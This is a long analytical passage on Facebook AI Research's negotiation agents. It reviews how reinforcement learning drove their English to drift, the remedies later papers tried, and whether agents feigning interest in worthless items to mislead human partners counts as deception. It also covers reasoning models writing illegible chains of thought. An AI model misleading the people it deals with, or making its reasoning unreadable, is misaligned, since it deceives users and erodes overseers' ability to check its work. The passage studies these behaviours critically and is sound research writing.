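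Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, showed that an agent's wording can drift far from human messages even with supervised updates. They trained a word-by-word agent on FAIR's game, using FAIR's schedule for those updates. Its score against a simulated partner rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but its perplexity on human messages rose from 5.23 to 8.23. A human message of average length became about 31 times less probable, compared with 1.7 times in FAIR's experiment. Across all the test scenarios, the agent went from using 109 different messages to using five. It had learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in.

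The two experiments used different networks, so it is hard to say why the same schedule worked so much better for FAIR. Three later projects tried to remove the cause of the drift from English by separating the choice of move from the choice of words.

### Choosing a move, then finding the words

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, divided the agent into three parts:

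1. A parser with hand-written rules turns each incoming message into a coarse dialogue act, such as "propose" with a number of books, hats and balls, or simply "agree".
2. A neural network, the manager, reads the sequence of acts and chooses the next one.
3. A generator looks for human messages that expressed the same kind of act in a similar context, picks one and fills in the new details.

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which chooses among fewer than ten kinds of act. It cannot damage the English, because people wrote the sentences.

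He and colleagues tested the agents with workers on Mechanical Turk, who rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour.

| Partner | Human-likeness | Own score | Worker's score | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-based agent, imitation only | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% |
| Word-based agent, after reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Act-based agent, imitation only | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% |
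| Act-based agent, after reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Act-based agent with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 72% |
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% |

After reinforcement learning, the act-based agent seemed much more human than the word-based one, which tended to repeat a single demand such as "i need the ball". However, He and colleagues trained the word-based agent without the interleaved supervised updates that FAIR used as a safeguard, so the comparison, in which it scored 1.7, is harsher than a test of FAIR's method would have been.

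Separating the wording from the strategy did not improve the strategy. The act-based agent learned to make an offer and refuse to compromise, and its score with people fell from 5.2 to 3.3. As in FAIR's study, the tactic worked on the simulated partner but drove people away.

The agent with the best results did not use reinforcement learning. A model trained on human dialogues chose the kind of act, and hand-written rules chose the split. The agent kept an estimate of how much its partner valued each item. When it and its partner disagreed, it conceded the item with the lowest value to it relative to the value to its partner, and asked for something it thought was worth nothing to the partner. It scored as well as the act-based imitator, agreed more often and came closest to human behaviour. But somebody has to write such rules for every new task, which FAIR had wanted to avoid.

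### Learning the moves from the dialogues

Yarats and Lewis had the network learn its own set of moves, in the form of 50 message codes for each pool of items. They trained the codes to predict the partner's reply and the likely deal, rather than the words of the message itself. "I need the hat" and "you can have everything but the hat" could therefore share a code, while two sentences that differed only in "one" and "two" could get different ones.

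A second network learned to turn a code into English, given the conversation so far. It had no direct access to the player's values, so it had to rely on the code for the content of the offer. A third part, the predictor, used the values and the conversation to choose the code. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the predictor, so the network that wrote the sentences did not change.

This made the agents less likely to repeat the same demand. An agent repeated a message word for word in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for a version trained with FAIR's method. In automatic tests, training only the predictor also led to higher rewards at the same perplexity.

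The tests with people are less clear. Yarats and Lewis ran 1,415 dialogues in which workers rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Partner | Score | Language rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-by-word agent, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word-by-word agent, after reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word-by-word agent, with rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Agent with codes, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 |
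| Agent with codes, after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Agent with codes and rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

The agent with codes scored higher and got better language ratings in every pairing. But reinforcement learning lowered its language rating by 0.08 and the word-by-word agent's by 0.04. With around 200 dialogues per row, differences this small could easily be chance. The ratings are evidence that the codes gave better English overall, but not that they kept it from getting worse during reinforcement learning.

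(In this test, reinforcement learning raised the word-by-word agent's score with people, whereas in 2017 it had lowered it. Yarats and Lewis did not specify whether failed talks counted as zero. If they left them out, the two results would be easier to reconcile, since FAIR's agent had also scored slightly more per completed deal after reinforcement learning.)

Zhao and colleagues took a similar approach with a much larger set of codes. Their best agent on this game described each message with ten variables that could each take 20 values, which allows about ten trillion combinations. An encoder chose the combination from the conversation, and a decoder turned it into words. The score then reinforced the code chosen at each turn instead of the individual words:

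$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $c_t$ is the conversation before turn $t$, $z_t$ is the code, and $R_t$ is the credit. The agent makes one decision per turn, so a dialogue of 50 words may contain only three or four decisions that share the credit. The decoder's parameters do not appear in the equation, so Zhao and colleagues could drop the supervised updates.

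| Against the simulated partner | Perplexity | Score | Agreement | Different messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Words, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Codes, before reinforcement learning | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Codes, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The agent with codes scored about a third of a point lower than the word-based agent but kept much more of its English. It also used more kinds of message after training than before, including questions about what its partner wanted. The decoder had not changed, but perplexity still rose because the encoder was choosing moves that people would have chosen less often.

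Zhao and colleagues did not test these agents with people. Given what happened to FAIR's agents and to those of He and colleagues, the score of 7.27 is probably a poor guide to how the agent would do against a person who can walk away.

### Measuring drift in translation

Drift is hard to measure in bargaining because there is no correct version of a message to compare it with. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used translation instead. One agent translated French captions of photographs into English, and another translated that English into German. After both had learned from human translations, the researchers trained them together, rewarding the first agent only when its English helped the second produce the right German.

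The captions also existed in English, so the researchers could check the intermediate messages against them. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
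| Both learn, added reward for likely English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both learn, added rewards for likely English and for matching the photograph | 24.75 | 28.08 |

With no reward for English, the English score fell by more than half while the German improved. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the" and then repeated "table" six times. The German translator still turned it into a sentence about an older man in black looking at a table. One pair of agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of 35 captions, although nothing in their training data linked the words.

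This is better evidence than the Bob and Alice transcript that two networks trained together can communicate through broken English, because the German output shows what information got through. Lee and colleagues also found that the first agent had no incentive to end its sentences and kept sending the same word, so they capped the length. That fits the explanation that Alice's loops were partly meaningless. Unlike bargainers, however, the two translators had a fully shared goal.

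Rewarding likely English also improved the German, so the agents could stay close to English without performing worse. But likely English doesn't always preserve the original meaning. Agents trained with that reward alone overused common words and quotation marks, and the photographs helped to preserve the meaning.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game to test a method similar to FAIR's supervised updates. They added the imitation loss to the task loss at every step and varied the imitation loss's weight. At a weight of 0.1, the German improved by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but the German scored 0.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively, than with their own method.

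In that method, a copy of the agent trains on the task for a short time, and the original then learns to imitate the copy's messages. The imitation is brief, so regular patterns carry over better than oddities. German improved by 12.6 points with no loss of English. When the researchers stopped the imitation rounds and continued ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate at once. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues reported that this method made human text less probable under the model, while adding the imitation loss could lead to a collapse late in training, and they combined the two approaches.

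### Penalising distance from a reference model

Developers of large language models commonly use another safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on the field, gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

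$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In the bargaining game, $x$ would be the player's values and the conversation so far, $y$ would be the next message, and $r$ would be the points the player then scored. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would be a frozen copy of the imitation model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

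The logarithm is a sum of one term per word. If the learner gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the reference gives it 0.2, that word adds 0.4 times $\beta$ to the penalty. If the learner gives another "to me" a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, the repeat adds 6.2 times $\beta$, and the next improbable repeat adds a further penalty.

Without any penalty, according to Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, maximising the reward makes a language model collapse onto a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, they showed, training approximates a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The ideal result is

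$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

When Bob and Alice drifted from English, their score gave them no reason to prefer it to an odd wording that worked as well. Under the formula, two wordings with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, so if English was 1,000 times more likely, it stays 1,000 times more likely.

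The protection depends on $\beta$. If the odd wording earns one point more than English, English is still 368 times more likely when $\beta = 1$, but the odd wording is 22 times more likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

FAIR's supervised updates check something different. They ask how probable the learner finds messages that people wrote, whereas the KL penalty examines the messages the learner writes itself. Imagine a learner that produces gibberish half the time and is otherwise unchanged. Each human message is half as probable as before, which adds only 0.69 to the imitation loss per message and raises perplexity by less than 10%. If the reference model would write such gibberish once in a million messages, the KL divergence is at least 6.2. (FAIR's agent was nothing like this, since people could converse with it, but the example shows how little a small rise in perplexity can rule out.)

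Lu and colleagues list KL minimisation and alternating supervised training as separate groups of remedies and trace them to different papers, so neither seems to be a refinement of the other.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the penalty encouraged varied output and kept the model within the range where its learned reward was reliable. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

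Like the supervised updates, though, the KL penalty discourages changes in strategy as well as changes in language. If the imitation model would refuse an offer only 10% of the time, an agent that always refuses receives a penalty of 2.3 times $\beta$, even when its refusal is in perfect English. Separate codes for moves address this better, because training can change how the agent chooses moves without changing the part that writes sentences. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes another compromise, in which the penalty is strong where the original model was confident and weak where it was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty when language models learned to add numbers, a much narrower task than negotiation.

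### When a model's reasoning becomes hard to read

Reinforcement learning can also change the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained with rewards for correct answers without first fine-tuning it on examples of readable reasoning. Its reasoning was often hard to follow and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced performance.

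In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose found that several models wrote reasoning that people found hard to follow and then gave readable answers. Accuracy dropped when a model had to use only the legible parts, which suggests that some of the strange text was useful. But across repeated attempts at the same question, less legible reasoning was not associated with better answers. A similar test could have shown whether Alice's repetitions mattered.

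The same model writes this reasoning and then uses it, so no second agent has to understand it. Each training update can therefore change the writer and the reader at once, and there is no separate partner to hold fixed during training. The reward also depends on the final answer, which people or programs check, so the answer can stay in clear English while the reasoning drifts. In FAIR's game, the messages that drifted were ones a human partner would have had to read.

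## The feigned interest in worthless items

In the study's other well-known finding, Lewis and colleagues reported that some agents asked for an item worth nothing to them and later gave it up as though they were compromising. The conversation is easy to follow because the agents that FAIR tested with people wrote readable English.

### What the researchers reported

The paper covers this behaviour only briefly. The introduction mentions "instances" of it, and the analysis section mentions "numerous cases" and prints one. Lewis and colleagues gave no count or rate for any of the four systems, so "numerous" could mean a small percentage of the conversations or most of them. They also did not compare the agents with human players or report whether agents scored more when they feigned interest.

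Facebook repeated the claim in its announcement, again without figures. It called the tactic one "that people use regularly" and wrote that the bot had discovered it, not that the researchers had programmed it. But if people use the tactic regularly, an agent trained on human dialogues could have copied it instead.

The press made the feigned interest sound habitual. On the day of the announcement, Reynolds (2017) wrote in New Scientist, in *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain*, that the bot "started pretending it really wanted" items of little or no value to it. Facebook's paper supports only the weaker claim that the researchers saw this happen more than a few times.

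### The printed dialogue

The pool in the printed example held four books, two hats and one ball. For RL+ROLLOUTS, each hat was worth 5 points and the other items were worth nothing. For the person, each book was worth 1 point, and each hat and the ball were worth 2 points apiece.

The agent first offered the ball in return for everything else. The person refused, writing that the ball "is not going to give me anything". The agent then wrote that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest, and the person accepted.

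| Split | Agent | Person | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's opening: ball to the person, the rest to the agent | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| The deal: hats to the agent, books and ball to the person | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Alternative: one hat each, books and ball to the person | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The agent feigned interest in the books, claiming them in its first message and giving them up in its second. This concession raised the person's score from 2 to 6 without lowering the agent's.

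But the opening asked for nearly everything, which is an ordinary way to start bargaining. The same system also offered the balls for everything else in the dialogue where it held out for a book and a hat. The balls were worthless to it there and everything else was valuable, so the proposal reflected its values accurately. In the present dialogue, "everything else" happened to include four worthless books. An agent that always opened by offering the balls for the rest would look candid in one dialogue and deceptive in the other. Two dialogues can't establish that RL+ROLLOUTS had this habit, but they are consistent with it.

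The dialogue does not show that the deal depended on the agent's opening. According to the caption, the agent's initial interest in the books let it compromise and still get the maximum score. But the agent's second proposal gave the person 6 of their 10 points, and they might have accepted it just as quickly if the agent had made it first. In the other dialogue, the candid opening led to the same final scores.

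The person's reply is odd, because the ball was worth 2 points to them. A misprint is unlikely, because the agent's two hats account for all 10 of its points, so the ball is worth nothing to the agent and, under the rules, must be worth something to the person. The person may have meant that 2 points was hardly anything, misread the list, or understated the ball's value to get a better offer.

The human makes the plainest misstatement of value in the example. The agent never claimed that the books were worth anything to it, and its one statement about its needs, that it needed the hats, was true. The person's reply is at least as good evidence of a deceptive strategy as the agent's opening, yet most people would want more than one line before calling the person a liar.

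### Why a worthless item makes a good concession

Under FAIR's rules, any item that is worthless to the agent has some value to its partner, so the agent loses nothing by giving it up and looks generous. In other negotiations this isn't guaranteed, because the other side may not value the item either.

If the agent in the printed dialogue had asked only for the hats and the person had wanted more, the agent could have given up only a hat, losing 5 points. Because it had also asked for the books, it could give those up instead. This works only if the partner believes that giving up the books is a sacrifice. Facebook assumes in its description of the game that players reason this way, inferring that someone who says they want the ball must value it highly.

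The tactic can backfire if the partner takes the request at face value. The person could have answered the opening by offering all four books and keeping the hats and the ball. That would have seemed generous if the agent had wanted the books, but it would have left the agent with no points.

Something similar happened to a person in the same game. He et al. printed two chats between their agents and human partners to show that one agent gave in quickly and the other was harder to persuade. In both chats, the players were dividing two books, one hat and two balls. A book was worth 3 points to the person, a ball 2 and the hat nothing. A book was worth 4 points to the agent, the hat 2 and the balls nothing.

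In one chat, the person wrote "i need a hat and a book", and the agent agreed. The person got a book, one ball and the hat, which was worthless to them, and scored 5 points, while the agent scored 4. Exchanging the hat for the other ball would have given the person 7 points and the agent 6. In the other chat, the person asked for the hat and one book, but gave up both when the agent insisted. They kept the two balls and scored 4 points, while the agent scored 10.

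In the second chat, a person asked for a worthless item and then conceded it, which outwardly resembles FAIR's example, but the person got nothing in return. The person may have wanted a bargaining chip or may not have checked the list, and the text would look the same either way.

### Copying, reward or planning

The printed dialogue can't show whether RL+ROLLOUTS asked for the books because of the human dialogues, its training on scores or its planning.

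The network learned how to open a negotiation from the human dialogues. If people often asked for items that were worthless to them, it would have learned to do the same. Lewis and colleagues evidently did not think people did this often, since they wrote that users were "generally honest" in the training data. They made the remark in passing, while explaining why planning might produce deceptive messages, and gave no figures to support it.

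Even if the remark is right, it doesn't rule out copying. An honest person could propose trading the ball for everything else without meaning to mislead anyone. The network could have learned this opening from people who wanted the other items, then used it when most of those items were worthless to it. This would only require the network to match its requests to its values imperfectly. If copying is the main source of the behavior, the imitation model should already ask for worthless items, and the later training and planning should add little to that tendency.

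If claiming the books made partners more willing to accept a later offer, reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit. Two features of the training make this less likely. Earlier words received less credit for the final reward, so in a conversation as short as the printed example, the opening would have received roughly a fifth as much as the last words. The frozen partner also accepted the learner's demands so readily that the learner seldom needed to concede anything to reach a deal.

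Reward may simply have taught the agent to ask for more, because doing so usually raises its score. A demand for the hats earns 10 points if the partner accepts it, and a demand for the hats and the worthless books earns the same 10, so the score gives the agent no reason to leave the books out. Under either explanation, the agent trained only by reinforcement learning should ask for worthless items more often than the imitation model does. If it has learned to ask for more of everything, its requests for valuable items should rise too.

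Lewis and colleagues suggested that the feigned interest could arise through selection by rollouts. A deceptive message may be improbable under a network trained on honest people's dialogue, but the planner can still choose it if it is among the ten candidates the network generates.

The simulations must then favour the larger demand. They would do so for the right reason if the simulated partner refused that demand and then accepted the compromise more readily than it would have accepted the same terms at the start. But the simulated partner gave in easily, and may often have accepted the larger demand outright. Asking for the hats alone and asking for the hats and books would then each earn 10 points, and chance differences among five simulations could decide whether the agent claimed the books.

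If the rollouts cause the feigned interest, ROLLOUTS should ask for worthless items more often than the imitation model, even though both use the same network. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main one.

| Main source | Imitation model | Reinforcement learning only | ROLLOUTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying people | About as often as people | Little change | Little change |
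| Reward | Seldom | More often | Seldom |
| Rollouts | Seldom | Seldom | More often |

The table omits RL+ROLLOUTS because all three explanations predict that it would feign interest. The paper's only example comes from this system, which provides the least evidence about the cause.

A useful count of feigned interest would cover only conversations in which the player had a worthless item, and would include the human dialogues. FAIR released those dialogues with the players' values, so researchers can check how honest people were. The count would also have to separate requests the player later withdrew from requests the partner granted.

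Even a higher rate for one system wouldn't show that the requests served a purpose. One check would be to keep the pool from the printed dialogue but make each book worth 1 point and each hat 3 to the agent. An agent that asks for the books equally often when they are worth 0 points and when they are worth 1 is probably making the same demand whatever their value. Another check would be to fix the agent's first message, so that it asks for only the hats in half the conversations and for the hats and books in the other half, and then let it bargain as usual. If it scored more after the larger demand, claiming the books would be a useful tactic. Lewis and colleagues reported neither comparison.

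Newer agents may also get the tactic from their instructions. For this game, *IB-RL* (2026) prompts a language model to "concede low-value items strategically". A model with that prompt might well give up worthless items to win something better, but this wouldn't show that it had discovered the idea by playing.

### What people do when an issue is worthless to them

Psychologists have measured how often human negotiators misrepresent what they want. In *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, O'Connor and Carnevale (1997) studied issues on which both sides want the same outcome without realising it. For example, an employer and a job candidate might both prefer the office in Boston. The candidate can pretend to prefer Chicago, then ask for a higher salary in return for accepting Boston.

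In their laboratory simulation, participants used this kind of misrepresentation in 28% of negotiations. It was more common among self-interested participants, less common when both sides had recognised their shared interest, and led to favourable outcomes. Some participants actively misstated their preference, while others kept quiet about it when the other side offered what they already wanted.

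FAIR's game has no issue of this kind, because no player is ever better off with fewer items. The candidate in the example wants the outcome they pretend to concede, whereas FAIR's agent scored the same no matter who got the books. The 28% figure is therefore a poor benchmark for the agents, though it makes it less surprising that a model of human bargaining might behave similarly.

A closer parallel is *Loose with the truth* (Olekalns and Smith, 2007), which gave one party an issue with no value to them in order to trigger deception. It found more deception when the other party seemed benevolent and trustworthy. FAIR's generator created much the same temptation to deceive whenever it made an item worthless to a player, although the researchers had designed the values to make the game competitive.

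Olekalns, Kulik and Chew, in *Sweet Little Lies*, had 120 students negotiate an employment contract in pairs. The contract covered nine issues, including salary, holidays and moving expenses. The type of job was worth no points to the employer, and the length of the contract was worth none to the employee. The researchers told half the pairs to compete and half to accommodate each other, then transcribed the talks and had two coders look for two kinds of deception:

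- A false claim of value, such as an employee saying that contract length was very important to them.
- Any use of the worthless issue in a trade, such as accepting a two-year contract in return for higher moving expenses.

Negotiations contained an average of 0.64 false claims and 0.95 such trades, although not every negotiator used either. People who made more of these trades earned more points, and the gain came from issues on which both sides could benefit by trading. False claims made no significant difference to the score. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the tactic, so better negotiators may simply have used it more.

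Under these coding rules, the agent in FAIR's printed dialogue made no false claim of value, but it did use worthless items in two trades. It first offered the ball for everything else, then the books and the ball for the hats. The candid opening in the other dialogue, which offered the balls for the book and the hat, would also count as deception, because the rule does not require negotiators to have shown interest in an item before giving it up. The rule would therefore cover more cases than Lewis and colleagues' description of feigned interest, and a rate for FAIR's agents would mean little unless readers knew which definition was used.

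### Whether the pretence changes the partner's answer

In 2016, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, tested how people respond to false claims about preferences when the offer stays the same. They recruited 75 people on Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine dividing a basket of fruit. Each participant read a scripted dialogue that ended with an opponent's offer. In one group the opponent falsely claimed to share the participant's preferences, in another the opponent was honest, and in the third the opponent asked questions but revealed nothing. Participants rated the offer's fairness and their trust in the opponent from 1 to 5.

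| Opponent's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer | Trust in the opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsely claimed the same preferences | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
| Honest | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

People were significantly more likely to accept the same offer when they heard the lie than when they heard either of the alternatives. Participants who heard the truth could see that the opponent was keeping most of the extra value. The groups were small and the negotiation was imaginary, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the effect. The experiment also didn't measure how often people lie.

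Gratch and colleagues called this the fixed-pie lie, because it makes the negotiation look like a contest over a fixed total. In their formal version, the liar chooses false values $\bar a_i$ so as to gain as much as possible by their true values $a_i$, while the deal still appears fair:

$$\max_{\bar a}\; \sum_i a_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \bar a_i x_i \le \sum_i b_i y_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the amounts of item $i$ that go to the liar and the partner, and $b_i$ is the item's value to the partner. The deal must also look efficient under the false values. When the liar knows the partner's preferences, the best lie is to claim to share them, at least if both sides only rank the items and every item can be divided into the same number of parts.

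The condition that the deal must look fair helps explain FAIR's example, even though the game's values are not simple rankings. If the person had assumed that the agent shared their values, they would have counted the two hats as 4 points for the agent and the books and ball as 6 points for themselves. The deal would have looked slightly in their favor, while the agent actually scored 10.

The agent could have created that impression without mentioning the books. Gratch and colleagues drew on earlier research showing that people often assume the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own. Someone who assumed this would have seen the same 6 to 4 split if the agent had asked for the hats straight away. Claiming the books may have strengthened the impression, or it may only have added a refusal to a negotiation that would have ended the same way.

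The lie was also risky because FAIR's agent claimed the books in its first message, before the person had revealed anything. Gratch and colleagues warned that lying before learning the partner's preferences can trap the liar into accepting something they don't want. In their simulations, honesty sometimes did better than lying when the agent had asked only some of its questions.

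## Whether the feigning counts as learned deception

Lewis and colleagues discussed the feigned interest under the heading "Models learn to be deceptive". In their introduction, they wrote that the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", just by pursuing their goals. They also called deceit a complex skill that children learn relatively late and that requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs".

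The paper has no separate evidence that the agents formed hypotheses about beliefs. The reasoning seems to be that deceit requires such hypotheses, and the agents deceived, so they must have formed them. But by the same standard, if nobody has shown that the agents considered what their partners believed, nobody has shown that they were deceitful. The work on children that Lewis and colleagues cited is about lying to conceal a transgression, in which a child denies doing something they know they did. In the printed dialogue, the agent asked for four books that were worth nothing to it and then gave them up, without denying anything.

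Whether that was deception depends on the definition, and philosophers, biologists and AI researchers use different ones.

### Intending to cause a false belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional view is that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Lying is narrower because a liar must make a statement, believe it to be false, and intend the person they are addressing to believe it.

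The agent did not lie in this sense. It opened by offering the ball in return for everything else, which is a proposal, not a statement about what the books were worth. It could still have been deceptive, because people can deceive without saying anything false. The encyclopedia's examples include wearing a wedding ring when unmarried and packing a bag, as if for a holiday, to catch a thief. However, deceiving, unlike lying, requires success, so an attempt that fools nobody is not deception.

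For the printed dialogue to count, three things would have to be true:

- **The person came to believe something false**, such as that the books were valuable to the agent. The paper has no record of what the workers believed, and this person's replies don't settle it.
- **The agent took that belief to be false.** The network received its own values as input, including the zero for the books, so it had the relevant information. Whether that amounts to believing that the books were worthless is a harder question.
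- **The agent claimed the books in order to cause the belief.** Neither the training nor the planning measured what the partner believed. Both favoured messages that led to more points.

None of these has been established, so the study doesn't show deception in the traditional sense. Human negotiators also care mainly about the outcome and use a false belief only as a means to it, but a person who does this has some idea of how the false belief will help. FAIR's planner simulated replies to a candidate message and then computed a score, with no explicit step for what the partner would come to think.

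Some philosophers have proposed broader definitions of deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan dropped the requirement of intention and included cases where someone merely prevents another person from gaining a true belief, or allows them to go without one. By this definition, the agent would have deceived the person simply by leaving them unaware that it didn't want the books, but the person would also have deceived the agent by not revealing the value of the hats. The definition doesn't help much with this case because it covers everyone who bargains without revealing how much they value each item.

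### Misleading signals that pay

Biologists want to describe deception by animals that probably have no intentions about anyone's beliefs. The philosopher Brian Skyrms therefore replaced intention with benefit. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept his general view, though they reject his details. (This is the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, not Mike Lewis of FAIR.) On this view, a sender deceives a receiver if three conditions hold:

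1. The sender sends the receiver a signal.
2. The signal misleads the receiver.
3. The sender benefits from misleading the receiver.

The benefit matters because natural selection or learning can reinforce a signal that benefits its sender by misleading others, so the misleading is not an accident.

A signal can mislead without producing an outright false belief, by shifting the receiver's probabilities away from the truth. Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of a false possibility. Fallis and Lewis objected with the example of a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find nothing, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from a third to a half. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of a false possibility has risen, yet you have learned something true and nobody has misled you. Fallis and Lewis therefore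 count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

In the bargaining game, let $V$ mean that the books are worth something to the other player, and let $c$ mean that this player claims them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $V$ after the claim:

$$P(V \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(c \mid V)\,P(V) + P(c \mid \neg V)\,P(\neg V)}$$

Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the other player values the books. They expect players to claim the books 90% of the time when they want them and 30% of the time when they don't. The claim raises the probability to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or about 88%. If the books are worthless to the player, the claim has misled the person. But someone who expects players to claim the books 90% of the time in either case learns nothing from the claim and stays at 70%.

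Whether the opening misled the person therefore depends on what they expected from other players. Lewis and colleagues thought people were generally honest in the training dialogues, so a worker who believed they were facing another worker would probably have taken the request as a sign of real interest. The opening was likely misleading, but this is an inference, because nobody measured what the worker expected.

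Females of one firefly species copy the mating signal of another, lure its males and eat them. Once the males' responses have adjusted to how often the signal comes from a predator, the signal no longer shifts the odds in the wrong direction. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward consequence that, on their view, the signal is then sneaky but not deceptive. FAIR's workers had much less reason to adjust to the agents' habits, since they thought they were playing against people.

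The benefit is harder to establish. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would have received if the receiver had known the truth. In the printed dialogue, a person who knew that the agent wanted only the hats could have held out for one of them. If the agent had agreed, the person would have scored 8 instead of 6, and the agent 5 instead of 10. By this comparison, the agent may have benefited at the person's expense.

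Fallis and Lewis consider Skyrms's comparison too generous, because the sender may have had a better option that misled nobody. In one of their invented games, the sender would earn zero points if the receiver knew the truth, 4 with a misleading signal and 12 with an uninformative one. The misleading signal need not be reinforced in that case, so using it may be a mistake.

FAIR's agent could have asked for the hats alone. If the person would have accepted that just as readily, the agent gained nothing by asking for the books too, and the functional definition would not apply even if the request misled the person. The functional definition fits the feigned interest better than the traditional one because it requires no intention, but the study doesn't show that the agent gained by misleading the person.

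In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez argues that functional definitions of deception, such as Skyrms's, classify some perfectly cooperative, non-exploitative signalling as deceptive. Such signalling can occur when two sides bargain over items they value differently. The printed deal had a combined score of 16, the highest possible for that pool, so describing the outcome simply as the agent's gain and the person's loss would be misleading.

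### Definitions written for AI

Researchers can also infer intention from behaviour, without deciding whether a machine has mental states. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses such a definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome gave it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. The test is to imagine that the outcome is guaranteed whichever policy the agent chooses. If the agent would then be willing to switch to the alternative, it had been acting for the sake of that outcome.

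In the paper's example, a defender may be strong or weak, and an attacker decides whether to attack. The defender always stands its ground so that it appears strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. The defender therefore intends to prevent an attack by standing its ground.

For FAIR's agent, the alternative policy would be to ask only for the hats. Researchers could replace the simulated partner in the rollouts with one that always eventually accepts the hats deal, whatever the agent says first. If the planner preferred to claim the books with the ordinary simulated partner but not with the new one, it had been claiming them to win acceptance.

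That would be evidence of strategy, but winning acceptance is not the same as causing a false belief. To test for deceptive intent, the researchers would have to hold fixed the partner's beliefs about the agent's values while leaving the partner free to accept or refuse. FAIR's planner has no separate quantity for that belief. Lewis and colleagues reported neither experiment, so this definition also leaves the question open.

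Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception more broadly, as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They kept almost the same wording when the journal *Patterns* published their survey in 2024. Their definition requires a regular pattern of behaviour, but not that the system literally has beliefs or goals. They reason that a system that regularly misleads people poses much the same risk either way. The more recent survey *AI Deception* (2025) also refers to systems that induce false beliefs, but specifies that they do so to secure outcomes that benefit themselves.

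FAIR's agent easily meets the condition of pursuing an outcome other than the truth, because its score depended only on the items it got. Any agent trained to bargain for points would also meet it, even one that never misled anybody. It is harder to determine whether the agent caused false beliefs and whether it did so systematically.

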